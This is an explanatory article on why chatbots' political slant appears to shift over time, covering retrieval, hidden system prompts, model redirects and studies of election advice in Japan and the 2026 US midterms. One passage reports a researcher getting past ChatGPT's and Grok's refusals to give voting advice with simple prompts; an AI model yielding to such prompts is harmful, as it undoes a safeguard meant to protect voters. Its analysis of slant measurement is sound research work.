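# Live search and the dating of political slant in chatbots

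## What can change a chatbot's answers from one day to the next?

ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok are chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs a large language model, which writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likelier continuations. The model consists of weights, numbers that are set in training and do not change until the developer installs a new version. The weights contain nothing about this morning's news, so these products also search. When a user asks a question, their software fetches web pages or, in Grok's case, posts from the social network X, and adds them to the text the model reads, a step called retrieval.

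Retrieval complicates the dispute over whether chatbots lean politically, when they began to, and whether their owners made them do so. Slant here means a consistent lean in answers toward one party, viewpoint or person, measured over many questions and repeated runs. Its onset is the date when the slant, or a change in it, begins. A chatbot's answers can shift because the company changed the product, as people often suspect, or because the content on the web changed.

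### From question to answer

When a user asks a chatbot, "Are rent caps a good idea?", the company's software first assembles a text for the model. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Notes saved from the user's earlier chats may come next, followed by the question. The model then writes either an answer or search queries. If it writes queries, a search service compares them with its index (a stored catalogue of pages or posts), ranks the matches and returns the top ones. The software adds passages from these to the model's text. The model may run more searches before it writes an answer with links to a few of the pages.

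Something can change at every one of these points.

| What can change | Who can change it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | A version name |
| System prompt | The operator | A published copy, if the operator provides one |
| Search settings | The operator; programmers and workplace administrators for their own users | One's own settings |
| Search queries | The model writes them afresh each time | Those that the operator reports |
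| Index and ranking | The search supplier, often a different company | Only the results |
| Pages and posts | Anyone who publishes, edits or deletes | Everything public, if somebody saves it in time |
| Saved history and location | The user and the operator's software | One's own account |
| Chance | Nobody | Only the spread over repeated runs |

### The model and its instructions

A version name is weak evidence of which model weights produced an answer. According to the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software on top of language models, retired Grok names, including those beginning with "grok-3" and "grok-4", now silently redirect to newer models. A researcher whose program sent the same request to one of these names all year would have switched models on the day of the redirect without getting an error message.

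The system prompt is easier to change than the weights because a new prompt needs no training. How much outsiders know about it depends on the operator. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products. xAI, the company behind Grok, had also put prompts in a public repository, but its staff updated it by hand. When xAI blamed a prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, the wording it quoted appeared nowhere in the repository's published history. A public prompt archive can therefore lag behind the prompt in use or omit parts of it.

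Using the developer interface (API), which lets programs query a model for a fee, does not fully avoid this. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API. The model returned the correct date although he had not supplied it, which suggests that OpenAI adds a hidden prompt. It still returned the date when he supplied his own system prompt.

### The search

A chatbot may search the web on one run and not on the next. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, search is optional by default and depends on the prompt, though a programmer can make it compulsory. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visits for 24 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34 percent of those from Google's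 Gemini, though some visits may not have been logged. Where the model visited no pages, the user got an answer from its weights alone, while the next person to ask about rent caps may have got one based on the previous day's news.

Programmers can also set how much retrieved text reaches the model, the user's approximate location, and whether the search tool fetches live pages or relies on stored copies. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 sites or block up to 100. xAI's *X Search* lets them filter Grok's searches by account (up to 20) and by date. The developer documentation describes these controls but not the settings used in the public apps. A company could tighten a site filter in its own app without changing the published system prompt.

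The search queries can also change from run to run. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries before sending them to an outside search provider, and that it may send more specific ones after the first results arrive. "Are rent caps a good idea?" could become "rent control effects on housing supply" in one run and "rent control tenant outcomes" in another, and the two would return work by different economists. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that even cosmetic edits to a query cut the similarity of the sources behind Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, by 29 percent compared with running the identical query twice. The wording of the answers also changed.

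If a user has turned memory on, OpenAI may use saved facts about them when it rewrites their query for a search. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and the query becomes a search for vegan ones. Similarly, a landlord and a tenant who ask about rent caps could trigger different searches. Two people who type the same question into their own accounts and compare screenshots may therefore be comparing answers to different searches.

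A company other than the chatbot's developer may control the search index and its ranking. For workplace and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search engine that may receive the queries. A change in Bing's ranking could then alter ChatGPT's answers even if OpenAI changed nothing. Site owners can also affect the answers. A site must admit OpenAI's crawler to be eligible for ChatGPT's results, so a newspaper that blocks the crawler may disappear from them. xAI gives Grok a keyword search of X that sorts posts by "Top" or "Latest", and under "Latest" a busy afternoon of posting can replace all the results.

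### Cited sources and retrieved sources

The links under an answer are only some of the pages the chatbot consulted. OpenAI's in-text citations show only the most relevant references, but programmers can request a longer list of every address consulted. xAI's *Citations* makes the same distinction for Grok, whose fuller list includes pages that played no part in the answer. In data from Strauss and colleagues, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four.

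So a reader who finds four left-leaning newspapers cited under an answer on rent caps learns rather little about what the model read. The fuller lists help, but they come from the provider. Strauss and colleagues found that 7 percent of the GPT-4o models' citations did not appear in those models' own search logs, and they suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs before handing them over. OpenAI now describes its list as complete, but outsiders cannot check that.

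### Variation between runs

A chatbot asked the same question twice will often give different answers, with no cause that anyone could date. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, measured this with questions that could only be answered yes, no or mixed. They put each question to five search systems, then repeated it after five minutes and after 24 hours. Where a system allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. Depending on the system, 9 to 27 percent of the answers changed within five minutes. After 24 hours, the range was 10 to 28 percent. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews answered no, then yes five minutes later.

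The closeness of those two ranges matters for dating because answers given a day apart reverse about as often as answers given five minutes apart. Most of the questions were not political, so the exact rates may not apply to political ones, but there is little reason to expect answers to contested questions to be steadier. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) ran 200 prompts 50 times each on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for each of two countries, collecting 60,000 answers. They found that answers to subjective prompts were clearly less stable than answers to objective ones. Their prompts asked for lists, and two answers to the same prompt put a different item first 32 percent of the time.

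Setting the temperature to zero does not stop answers from changing, because the search index and the ranking can still vary. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this point and reports a 45-day record in which the sources behind an answer overlapped about as little within 24 hours as from one day to the next. Retrieval is not the only source of variation. In the data of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, even pairs of ChatGPT answers that shared both the search query and the cited sites scored only 0.82 for agreement, on a scale where 1 means the same list in the same order.

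The rest could come from the random choice of words, uncited pages, the routing of requests to different machines or models, or company experiments that give some users a different version. The researchers state that they cannot tell these causes apart from outside the company, so variation that looks random may include deliberate trials.

### How researchers score slant

Measuring political slant requires a set of questions and a rule for turning answers into numbers. In the oldest approach, researchers ask the model to agree or disagree with survey statements, such as "The government should cap rents", and place it on a political scale as if it were a respondent. Forced-choice questions work similarly, but the model must pick one of two options and can't decline. Other researchers let the model write freely and score the text. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) lists several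 versions of this method, including one study that had users rate answers for slant and another that compared a model's language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

Survey items are cheap and easy to repeat, but few people talk to a chatbot that way. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) calls much of the questionnaire work methodologically poor, but still accepts the left-leaning result because so many studies agree on it. That inference is weak where the studies share the same flaw. Such flaws matter less for dating the onset of a slant, because even a crude questionnaire can detect a change if its wording, options and scoring stay fixed. Researchers often use a second language model to score free-text answers, and an update to that model can shift the scores on a day when the chatbot did not change.

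A single screenshot meets none of these requirements, because it shows only one wording, one account and one run. Suppose a chatbot favours rent caps in 60 percent of runs and opposes them in 40 percent, on both Monday and Tuesday. If someone takes one screenshot each day, there is a 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the pair will show a shift against rent caps, and the same chance that it will show a shift in favour. People are also more likely to post pairs that show a startling change.

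More runs help identify the item a system most often puts first, but the number needed depends on how far that item leads. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the leader when its margin was wide. When the top two items were within ten percentage points of each other, eight runs identified the leader about half the time, and 25 runs did so about 60% of the time.

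### The owner complained on Monday

In an invented case, a chatbot has given mildly favourable answers about rent caps for months. On Monday morning the company's owner publicly complains that it is too soft on them. That afternoon a newspaper reports that a large city is scrapping its cap because construction has collapsed. On Tuesday users post answers from the chatbot that firmly oppose rent caps.

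The most obvious explanation is that the staff rewrote the system prompt overnight because the owner complained. Search results could also explain the change. By Tuesday, the newspaper story and the commentary on it would rank high for any query about rent caps, and an unchanged model that summarised those pages would also have turned negative. The results may include hundreds of posts quoting and arguing over the complaint, in which case the owner did cause the change, but without instructing anyone. A new model version, scheduled weeks earlier, may also have gone live that night. Or the answers did not change, and the complaint only led many people to ask a question that few had asked before.

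The news story is a confound: a second cause that varies along with the one under study and that an observer can mistake for it. A little probability shows why the calendar cannot remove it. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable each makes that evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(change on Tuesday | prompt edit) ÷ P(change on Tuesday | news story)

If an overnight edit would change the chatbot's answers on Tuesday with probability 0.6, and the news story would do so with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Someone who first thought the two causes equally likely would then favor the edit by only about 55 to 45. Timing can rule out a cause that came too late, such as an edit made on Wednesday, but it barely helps distinguish causes that arrived together, and both may well have acted at once. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence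 that would look different under each cause, such as whether the answers also changed with search switched off.

Even a perfectly measured onset shows only when users began to see a change. The company may have decided on the change well before then. Staff may agree on a new prompt on Monday, try it on a few users on Wednesday and release it to everyone the following week. A decision may also have no measurable effect, and answers may change without any decision by the company.

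A company's decision and the slant that users see can also be months apart. In March, the company might have set its search tool to prefer the newest posts, for reasons unrelated to housing. The setting would have made no difference to answers on rent caps until the Monday in the example, when the newest posts suddenly all took the same side. Users would first see the slant on Tuesday, although the company made its only decision in March.

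## How much does search change the political slant of an answer?

Researchers can measure the effect of search by keeping the model the same and changing what it can search. The simplest version is the search-off test, which asks the model the same questions with search disabled. Two 2026 studies compared voting advice this way, one in Japan and one in the United States. In the Japanese study, the main slant remained without search. In the US study, one model kept its slant, while the other mostly stopped answering.

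### Adding X to Grok's search

In the last week before Japan's election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked five model set-ups which of 11 parties to vote for (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, 2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two set-ups of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that searched the web and X. They used all five through the developer interface, with search on.

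Each query described an invented voter by gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. It also gave the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues, or no opinion. On nuclear power, for example, the left-leaning voter cited the Fukushima accident and wanted an urgent shift to renewable energy. The combinations produced 1,100 voters, and the researchers sent all 1,100 queries to each set-up every day for seven days. Technical faults removed two days of GPT-4o Mini queries, which left 36,300 in total.

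Both Grok set-ups ran on the same model, so the gap between them is roughly the effect of adding X, which was small overall. The radical-left party Reiwa gained 1.9 percentage points and the small Social Democratic Party 0.6, while the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost 1.4 points and the Japanese Communist Party 1.0. Miyazaki and Hall describe this as a modest leftward shift and point out that it contradicts the American view of X as a right-leaning source. Much of the shift was within the left, from the Communists to Reiwa.

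One flaw in the comparison is that the wording of the prompt changed along with the tool. One set-up was told to "search the web" and the other to "search the web and X". An instruction to consult X might lead a model to write different queries or give more weight to popular opinion, even before it receives any posts. Sending the longer instruction to both set-ups would have separated the two effects. The average shifts are so small that a slight effect of the wording could account for a good part of them.

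The averages also conceal much larger shifts on single issues. Adding the study's regression estimates to the shares for voters with no opinion gives these approximate figures for how often Grok recommended the Communists:

| Left-leaning opinion on | Web only | Web and X |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 92% | 67% |
| Cutting seats in parliament | 84% | 62% |
| Permanent residency for foreigners | 75% | 63% |
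| Espionage law | 92% | 92% |
| Social insurance | 88% | 96% |
| Defence spending | 76% | 87% |
| Separate surnames for spouses | 30% | 46% |

Each figure is based on about 300 answers, so chance would typically move the gap between two columns by three or four points, far less than the 25-point gap on nuclear power. Across all 25 conditions (two opinions on each of 12 issues, plus no opinion), the rises and falls nearly cancel, leaving the published loss of one point.

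A small average effect is therefore little reassurance to someone who tracks a few questions. If Grok had gained access to X overnight, that person would have recorded a sharp fall in support for the Communists by asking only about nuclear power, or a sharp rise by asking only about surnames.

Grok's advice to voters who stated no opinion also varied with the sources it searched. It recommended the LDP to 49.8 percent of them when it searched only the web and to 40.7 percent when it searched X as well. That gap is a little more than twice what chance would typically produce. It suggests that retrieved text may matter more when the question contains less information about the voter's views, though the pattern on nuclear power shows that retrieved text can also change the answer when a voter states an opinion.

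### A shift in one model between February and March

Party shares stayed broadly stable over the seven days, with no consistent trend in any model, even though Donald Trump endorsed the LDP and its leader, Takaichi Sanae, in a widely reported post on 6 February. Evidently, an unchanged model can give steady advice through a week of campaign news.

Over a longer period, one model did change. On 11 March, Miyazaki and Hall sent the same 1,100 profiles to four of the set-ups again (leaving out Grok with X), once with search on and once with it off. In February, GPT-5 Mini had recommended the Communists to 7 percent of voters who gave no opinion. In March, with search on, voters with right-leaning opinions got that recommendation 25 points less often than voters with none. The February gap was 6 points. (The study prints these as −0.25 and −0.06, on a scale where 1 means 100 percent.)

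Because a share cannot fall below zero, GPT-5 Mini must have recommended the Communists in March to at least a quarter of the voters with no opinion, more than three times the February rate. With search off on the same day, the gap was near zero.

The researchers conclude that the change came from searching the web after the election, and the evidence supports this conclusion. They requested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Mini and kept the questions the same. A general change to the weights or to a hidden prompt would probably have affected answers with search off too. But only 44 of the profiles had no opinion, so the finding rests on about a dozen answers from a single day.

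The search-off test cannot distinguish between two explanations for what changed in the search. News coverage after the election may have mentioned the Communists more, or more favourably. OpenAI may also have adjusted its search tool in those five weeks, for instance by ranking party websites higher. Either change would alter the answers only when search was on.

### The pull toward the Communist Party

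The study's main finding is that all five set-ups steered voters with left-leaning opinions toward the Communists, although other parties held the same positions. When a voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the set-up, even though Reiwa and the Social Democrats also opposed amending it.

Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models could read. The Communist Party runs an open website and a newspaper, *Akahata*, that looks like ordinary journalism, while major Japanese newspapers tell AI crawlers not to access their sites. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, the university's summary of the study, goes further, presenting the results as driven by the sources that models can access.

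If retrieved pages caused the pull, it should have disappeared when the researchers turned search off, but all four models they retested in March still favoured the Communists when the voter leaned left. The effect was as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, and substantially weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. The study's supplement calls the link between left-leaning opinions and the Communists "a structural feature of these models", which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in its abstract.

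GPT-5 Mini's citations fit this explanation. Party websites, mostly the Communists' own, were the leading type of source in 42 percent of its answers, and its pull weakened without search. But Grok cited mainly national newspapers, especially the business daily *Nikkei*, and it showed the strongest pull on the constitution. The newspapers' barriers had evidently not kept them out of Grok's results. Gemini almost never showed its links, so nobody can check whether party websites explain why its pull was weaker without search.

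So, as an account of live search, the explanation works for GPT-5 Mini, may work for Gemini, and fails for Grok and GPT-4o Mini. A modified version could still hold if open party pages entered the training data more easily than newspaper articles did, because the weights would then carry the same imbalance. Turning search off cannot test this, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

One simpler possibility is that models associate the Communist Party, which is a century old, with left-wing positions more strongly than they do Reiwa, which dates from 2019. Another is that the prompt listed the parties in a fixed order, with the Communists ahead of both Reiwa and the Social Democrats. A model that tends to choose the first suitable name on a list would favour the Communists with search on or off. Shuffling the list would have tested whether the order affected the answers.

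### Newer models and a small comparison group

On 17 March the researchers repeated the test on four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three again gave much the same result with and without search. In GPT-5.4, a left-leaning opinion raised the Communist share by 56 points with search and 60 without. The increases were 46 and 40 points for Grok, and 43 and 42 for Claude. The researchers could not make the comparison for Gemini, because without search it refused to choose a party for 96 of the 100 profiles.

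Search appeared to reverse Grok 4.20's response to right-leaning opinions. With search off, these opinions raised the chance that it recommended the LDP, a conservative party, by 29 points compared with no opinion, which is a sensible response. With search on, they lowered it by 33 points.

The comparison group, profiles with no opinion, had only four members per condition because usage limits had forced the researchers to drop the regions. These were a man and a woman in the city and a man and a woman in the countryside. The published estimates imply that Grok recommended the LDP to three or four of them with search on and to one or two with search off. The reversal depends heavily on those few answers. Among the 48 right-leaning profiles, the LDP's share works out at either 42 or 67 percent with search and either 54 or 79 percent without, so it may not have risen when search was off.

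The results for left-leaning voters are more reliable, since the effects are large and appear in several models. But all four models answered five weeks after the vote, so search could give them reports of who had won, which were not available to voters during the campaign.

### Forced choices in the American midterms

The American study found a much sharper partisan split. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran it on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. The studio asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It gave the models only the name of each race and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge.

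The most detailed count is in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that used Convovo's published data and code. With search on, GPT and Grok each answered three times per race, for a total of 1,437 answers per model. GPT chose a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers, and 1,082 of those choices (97 percent) were Democrats. Grok chose a major-party candidate in 1,038 answers, and 952 of those choices (92 percent) were Republicans.

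These percentages leave out refusals (313 from GPT and 375 from Grok) and a few answers that chose other candidates. Counting every answer, GPT recommended a Democrat 75 percent of the time and Grok recommended a Republican 66 percent of the time. These lower figures are a better guide to what a person asking the question would have received, while the higher ones measure party preference only among answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican.

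Local politics did not explain GPT's and Grok's midterm picks. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

Grok and GPT drew on different sources when they searched. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent and X in 41 percent, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, so a company's commercial agreements may influence which sources its model uses to answer questions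 about an election.

The models also searched for different things. GPT was more likely to look up healthcare and abortion, while Grok was more likely to look up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes didn't search for the Republican at all, while Grok was more likely to search for both. A model that looks up only one candidate will find more reasons to recommend that candidate, whatever the overall balance of the web.

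### What happened when Convovo turned search off

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh first reran 30 races without search. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to choose five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights", but that for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines its choice.

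In France, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that searches and sources seemed to strongly influence Grok's recommendations. In Germany, Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributed the political lean in the experiment to the choice of sources and topics.

Convovo then extended the test to all 479 races. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, and GPT did so in 43.

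The results do not show whether search created Grok's Republican lean, because Grok almost always refused to choose a candidate without search. In the first test, it chose in only 3 of 30 races, each time a Democrat. If it had been forced to choose in the other 27, the Republican share across all 30 could have been anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. The upper end is close to the 92 percent that Convovo measured with search on.

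The three Democratic choices are also weak evidence. A model that usually refuses will answer only in unusual races, perhaps those where one candidate is far better known or caught in a scandal. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as claims of sexual harassment. All three choices could therefore favor Democrats without being representative of the other 27 races.

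Search clearly made Grok more likely to answer. Its training or instructions may discourage it from giving voting advice unless it can cite sources, in which case search would have let it express a preference it already had. It is equally possible that Grok had no preference until it read the conservative voter guide, and the refusals are compatible with both explanations.

The test also changed two things at once. In the original question, the model had to identify the candidates. With search off, it often could not have done so, because the parties chose many of them after its training data ended. Convovo therefore supplied the candidates' names and parties in the main search-off version. This was reasonable, but any difference from the original answers could come from the missing search, the added names or both.

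The party labels are the greater problem. A model given the labels "Democrat" and "Republican" beside two names can choose by party even if it has no information about either person. Without search, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times out of 25, which may therefore reflect a preference between parties, while its choices with search on also reflected the information it found about the candidates. The labels may also have made Grok more cautious by making it obvious that the question was partisan.

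Convovo also ran a version that kept the original wording and changed only one thing, turning search off. Its weakness is that a model that does not know the candidates has a good reason to refuse. The most useful addition would be a version with search on and the names supplied. If Grok still chose Republicans there, the names and labels could not explain the refusals, and the only remaining difference would be that search was off.

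GPT's result is easier to interpret, but Parikh's phrase "in the weights" still goes too far. A lean that persists without search could come from the weights or from hidden instructions that the operator adds. Willison's experiment with the date suggested that OpenAI adds hidden text even to requests made through the developer interface. The search-off test shows only that GPT still favors Democrats without fresh web pages.

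### Unseen input and the public apps

Grok's hidden instructions are a more pressing question because Convovo could see their size. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. Parikh called this text potentially "hidden instructions".

The content of the text the company sends to the model is unknown. It may only describe the search tools, which a model needs before it can use them, or it may also include guidance on politics or on which sources to trust. If the company sends some of this text only when search is on, then turning search off removes instructions as well as web pages. Comparing the token count with search on and off would at least show whether the text gets longer or shorter.

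OpenAI objected to the study on other grounds. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the study tested a developer interface with a prompt that required a recommendation, and that this "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, did not reply in time for TechCrunch's report.

The objection has some force, since Convovo found that the public apps of both companies refused the same question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a separate study from Princeton, supports OpenAI on this point. The researchers had 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

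An app that refuses to recommend a candidate can still shift the slant of its answers. The Princeton group had each participant ask twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved very slightly toward the participant's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The sources hardly changed, and the difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The experiment measured the effect of memory, so it provides no direct evidence about search.

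Parikh replied to OpenAI that he later got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps' choices then largely matched his earlier results. If so, the apps and the developer interface differ mainly in how readily they answer. He also argues that the same preferences could affect milder questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. That is plausible, but his forced-choice questions do not test it.

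"Grok leans right" is too broad a conclusion to draw from Convovo's study. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation in which Grok's answers on political issues skewed left more often than not. Grok may therefore argue for left-leaning policies in one test and recommend Republican candidates in another. The tests may have used different versions of Grok or different search settings, so the contrast does not show that the question alone made the difference.

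### The same engine with other sources

A more direct way to test the effect of sources is to keep search on and change the list of sites. Truth Search, the search chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, appears to be an existing example. It runs on Perplexity's engine but selects its own sources. Brookings, the Washington research institute, counts it among the chatbots that conservative social media companies built to counter what they saw as liberal bias in mainstream chatbots.

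Asking Truth Search and Perplexity the same questions on the same day would show how much their answers differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the source list. Truth Social could also have written its own system prompt or chosen a different model from the several that Perplexity offers.

Perplexity has also used different sources in different parts of its product. For the 2024 American election, it opened a section with live data from the Associated Press and voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works (Fortune, 2024). A user who asked about a candidate there could have received an answer based on different sources than someone who used the ordinary search box.

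Researchers can run a cleaner test with the site filter in OpenAI's developer interface. They could have the same model answer 200 questions twice in one afternoon, using a different list of sites each time. The difference in slant between the two sets of answers would measure how strongly the model follows its sources. It would not show how much of the public app's slant comes from its sources, because that depends on which pages the app retrieves.

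### What a search-off result proves

The difficulty in all these studies is that retrieved pages are partly the model's own doing. The chain described earlier comes down to three steps:

queries = result of (question, weights, system prompt)

documents = result of (queries, search settings, index and ranking, what is on the web)

answer = result of (question, weights, system prompt, documents)

Turning search off removes the retrieved documents, along with any influence the weights and the system prompt had on them through the search queries. A lean that disappears without search therefore depended on retrieved material, but it could have begun in the model, which wrote the queries. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) make the same observation about the midterms in *Inside AI's election news diet*, noting that the models chose what to search for, read and cite.

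A model might give balanced answers on rent caps without search but always look up "rent control failures" when search is on. Almost any search engine will return critical pages for that query, so the answers turn negative. The lean disappears when a tester switches search off, so the tester might blame the web, although the cause is a habit the model acquired in training. In a real case, users noticed in July 2025 that Grok was searching for Elon Musk's opinions, and there too the choice of query could matter more than what is on the web.

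Parikh says that the search pattern determines Grok's choices, but he also suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify leans they already had. If so, Grok's lean existed before the search, and the search only supplied the arguments. The refusals cannot show which explanation is right.

The possible results of a search-off test support different conclusions:

| With search off, the lean | What follows | What remains open |
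|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | The model and its instructions can produce it alone | Whether it comes from weights or instructions |
| Weakens | Retrieved material strengthens it | Whether the queries, the search settings or the web are responsible |
| Disappears, and the model still answers | It depends on retrieved material | The same, plus any instructions sent only with search |
| Gives way to refusals | Search affects whether the model answers | Which way it would lean if it answered |

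Even the first row has a limit, because web pages may push in the same direction as the weights, with either one enough to produce the slant. GPT might choose Democrats without search because of its training, and also after reading a one-sided set of articles. Removing the articles would then change nothing, even though they would have influenced a more neutral model.

Dating a shift requires more than one such test. Suppose a chatbot favours rent caps today both with and without search. That shows a lean in the model or its instructions, but the lean may be years old, and the change that users noticed last Tuesday may have come from news the chatbot retrieved. The tester needs answers without search from before and after Tuesday. If those stayed the same while the answers with search changed, the change came through retrieval.

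A company could still have caused the change even if the search-off answers stayed flat at the same time. It might have installed new weights that produce different search queries but give the same answers when search is off. It might also have told the model to trust some websites more than others, which would have no effect when there are no websites to read.

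## Why does the retrieved material change when nobody has updated the chatbot?

A chatbot's sources can change when news breaks, a publisher opens or closes its site, a search company reorders its results, or somebody builds a site for chatbots to find. Each of these causes tends to leave a different trace, which is easier to interpret if we know how much sources normally differ between chatbots.

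### What five models read about the same races

Miyazaki and Thompson tracked which sources five models used in the last weeks of the 2026 midterm campaign. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked each model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day. On any given day, most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources.

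The models also searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini barely searched for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites, both of which Claude almost never cited. Grok cited the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet, but in Convovo's test the same month it often used a conservative voter guide. Convovo had asked Grok to pick a candidate, and that question may lead it to different pages.

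The same event can therefore change one model's answers without changing another's. If a candidate rewrites a campaign website, only GPT's answers might change, while a new poll might affect only Claude's. If several models with so few sources in common all shift in the same direction on the same day, a big news story is a likely cause. If only one shifts, the cause may be a change by its developer or a change to a website that only that model retrieves.

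The 10 percent figure comes from comparing different models on the same day. To date a shift, an observer has to compare one model's answers across days and check whether they differ more than its answers within a single day. Asking five times a day, as Miyazaki and Thompson seem to have done, makes both comparisons possible. Because sources vary so much within a single day, one unfamiliar site in a later day's list is weak evidence that anything changed.

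### News events

A team at MIT gave 12 models more than 12,000 prompts nearly every day from July to November 2024, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. During that time, Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate for president, and the words the models associated with the candidates changed. Fortune (2025) reports that Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for some of the adjectives on which Biden's fell, such as "charismatic" and "compassionate", while Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy".

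The researchers caution that the news may not have caused these shifts. A model could pick up the news only by searching or through an update to its weights or instructions. Comparing models that could search with those that could not would help separate these explanations.

A news event usually affects only some subjects. For example, answers about candidates change while answers about rent caps stay the same, and the newly cited pages are dated after the event. The shift may also be brief. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 models on false claims from June 2025, the month of the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, and the models failed 40 percent of the time. NewsGuard attributed the failures to fast-moving events, in which false claims spread before journalists have published accurate reports that the chatbots could find.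 If so, an unchanged chatbot could give a false answer on the first day and a correct one a week later.

But even major news may have no visible effect, as with Trump's endorsement in the Japanese study.

### Blocked and neglected pages

In late October, Duncan and Schaul (2026) reported in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that Ballotpedia, a long-established reference site on American elections, had been blocking ChatGPT during the 2026 campaign. Two researchers who had led analytics for Harris's 2024 campaign discovered the block. Ballotpedia's chief executive blamed faulty security settings and said the site had lifted the block the week before.

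The change did not require a decision by OpenAI, and Ballotpedia had not intended it. Such a block leaves a site missing from one chatbot's sources but present in another's. Grok's results in Convovo's test, for instance, included Ballotpedia. Miyazaki and Thompson's 18 days probably include the date the block ended, so a daily count of GPT's sources might show whether Ballotpedia returned immediately.

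A deliberate block, like those of the Japanese newspapers, is easier to date than one caused by a faulty security setting, which may leave no public record. Publishers usually announce deliberate blocks in a public file listing which pages crawlers may visit, and web archives often keep old copies of these files.

A site that stops updating can also distort a chatbot's answers. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, appears not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026. Other companies' chatbots still cite it. One analysis found roughly 356,000 citations, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. If a politician resigned in June, an answer based on a Grokipedia page could still describe them as in office, and a user who noticed might suspect the chatbot of protecting them.

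### ChatGPT's sudden loss of interest in Reddit

The best-documented change in a chatbot's sources happened in September 2025. *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025), a study by the marketing-software company Semrush, checked 230,000 prompts every week for 13 weeks on ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. ChatGPT linked to the discussion site Reddit in close to 60 percent of its answers in early August, but in around 10 percent by mid-September. Its links to Wikipedia fell from roughly 55 percent of answers to less than 20 percent. Links to the two sites did not fall comparably on the other two services.

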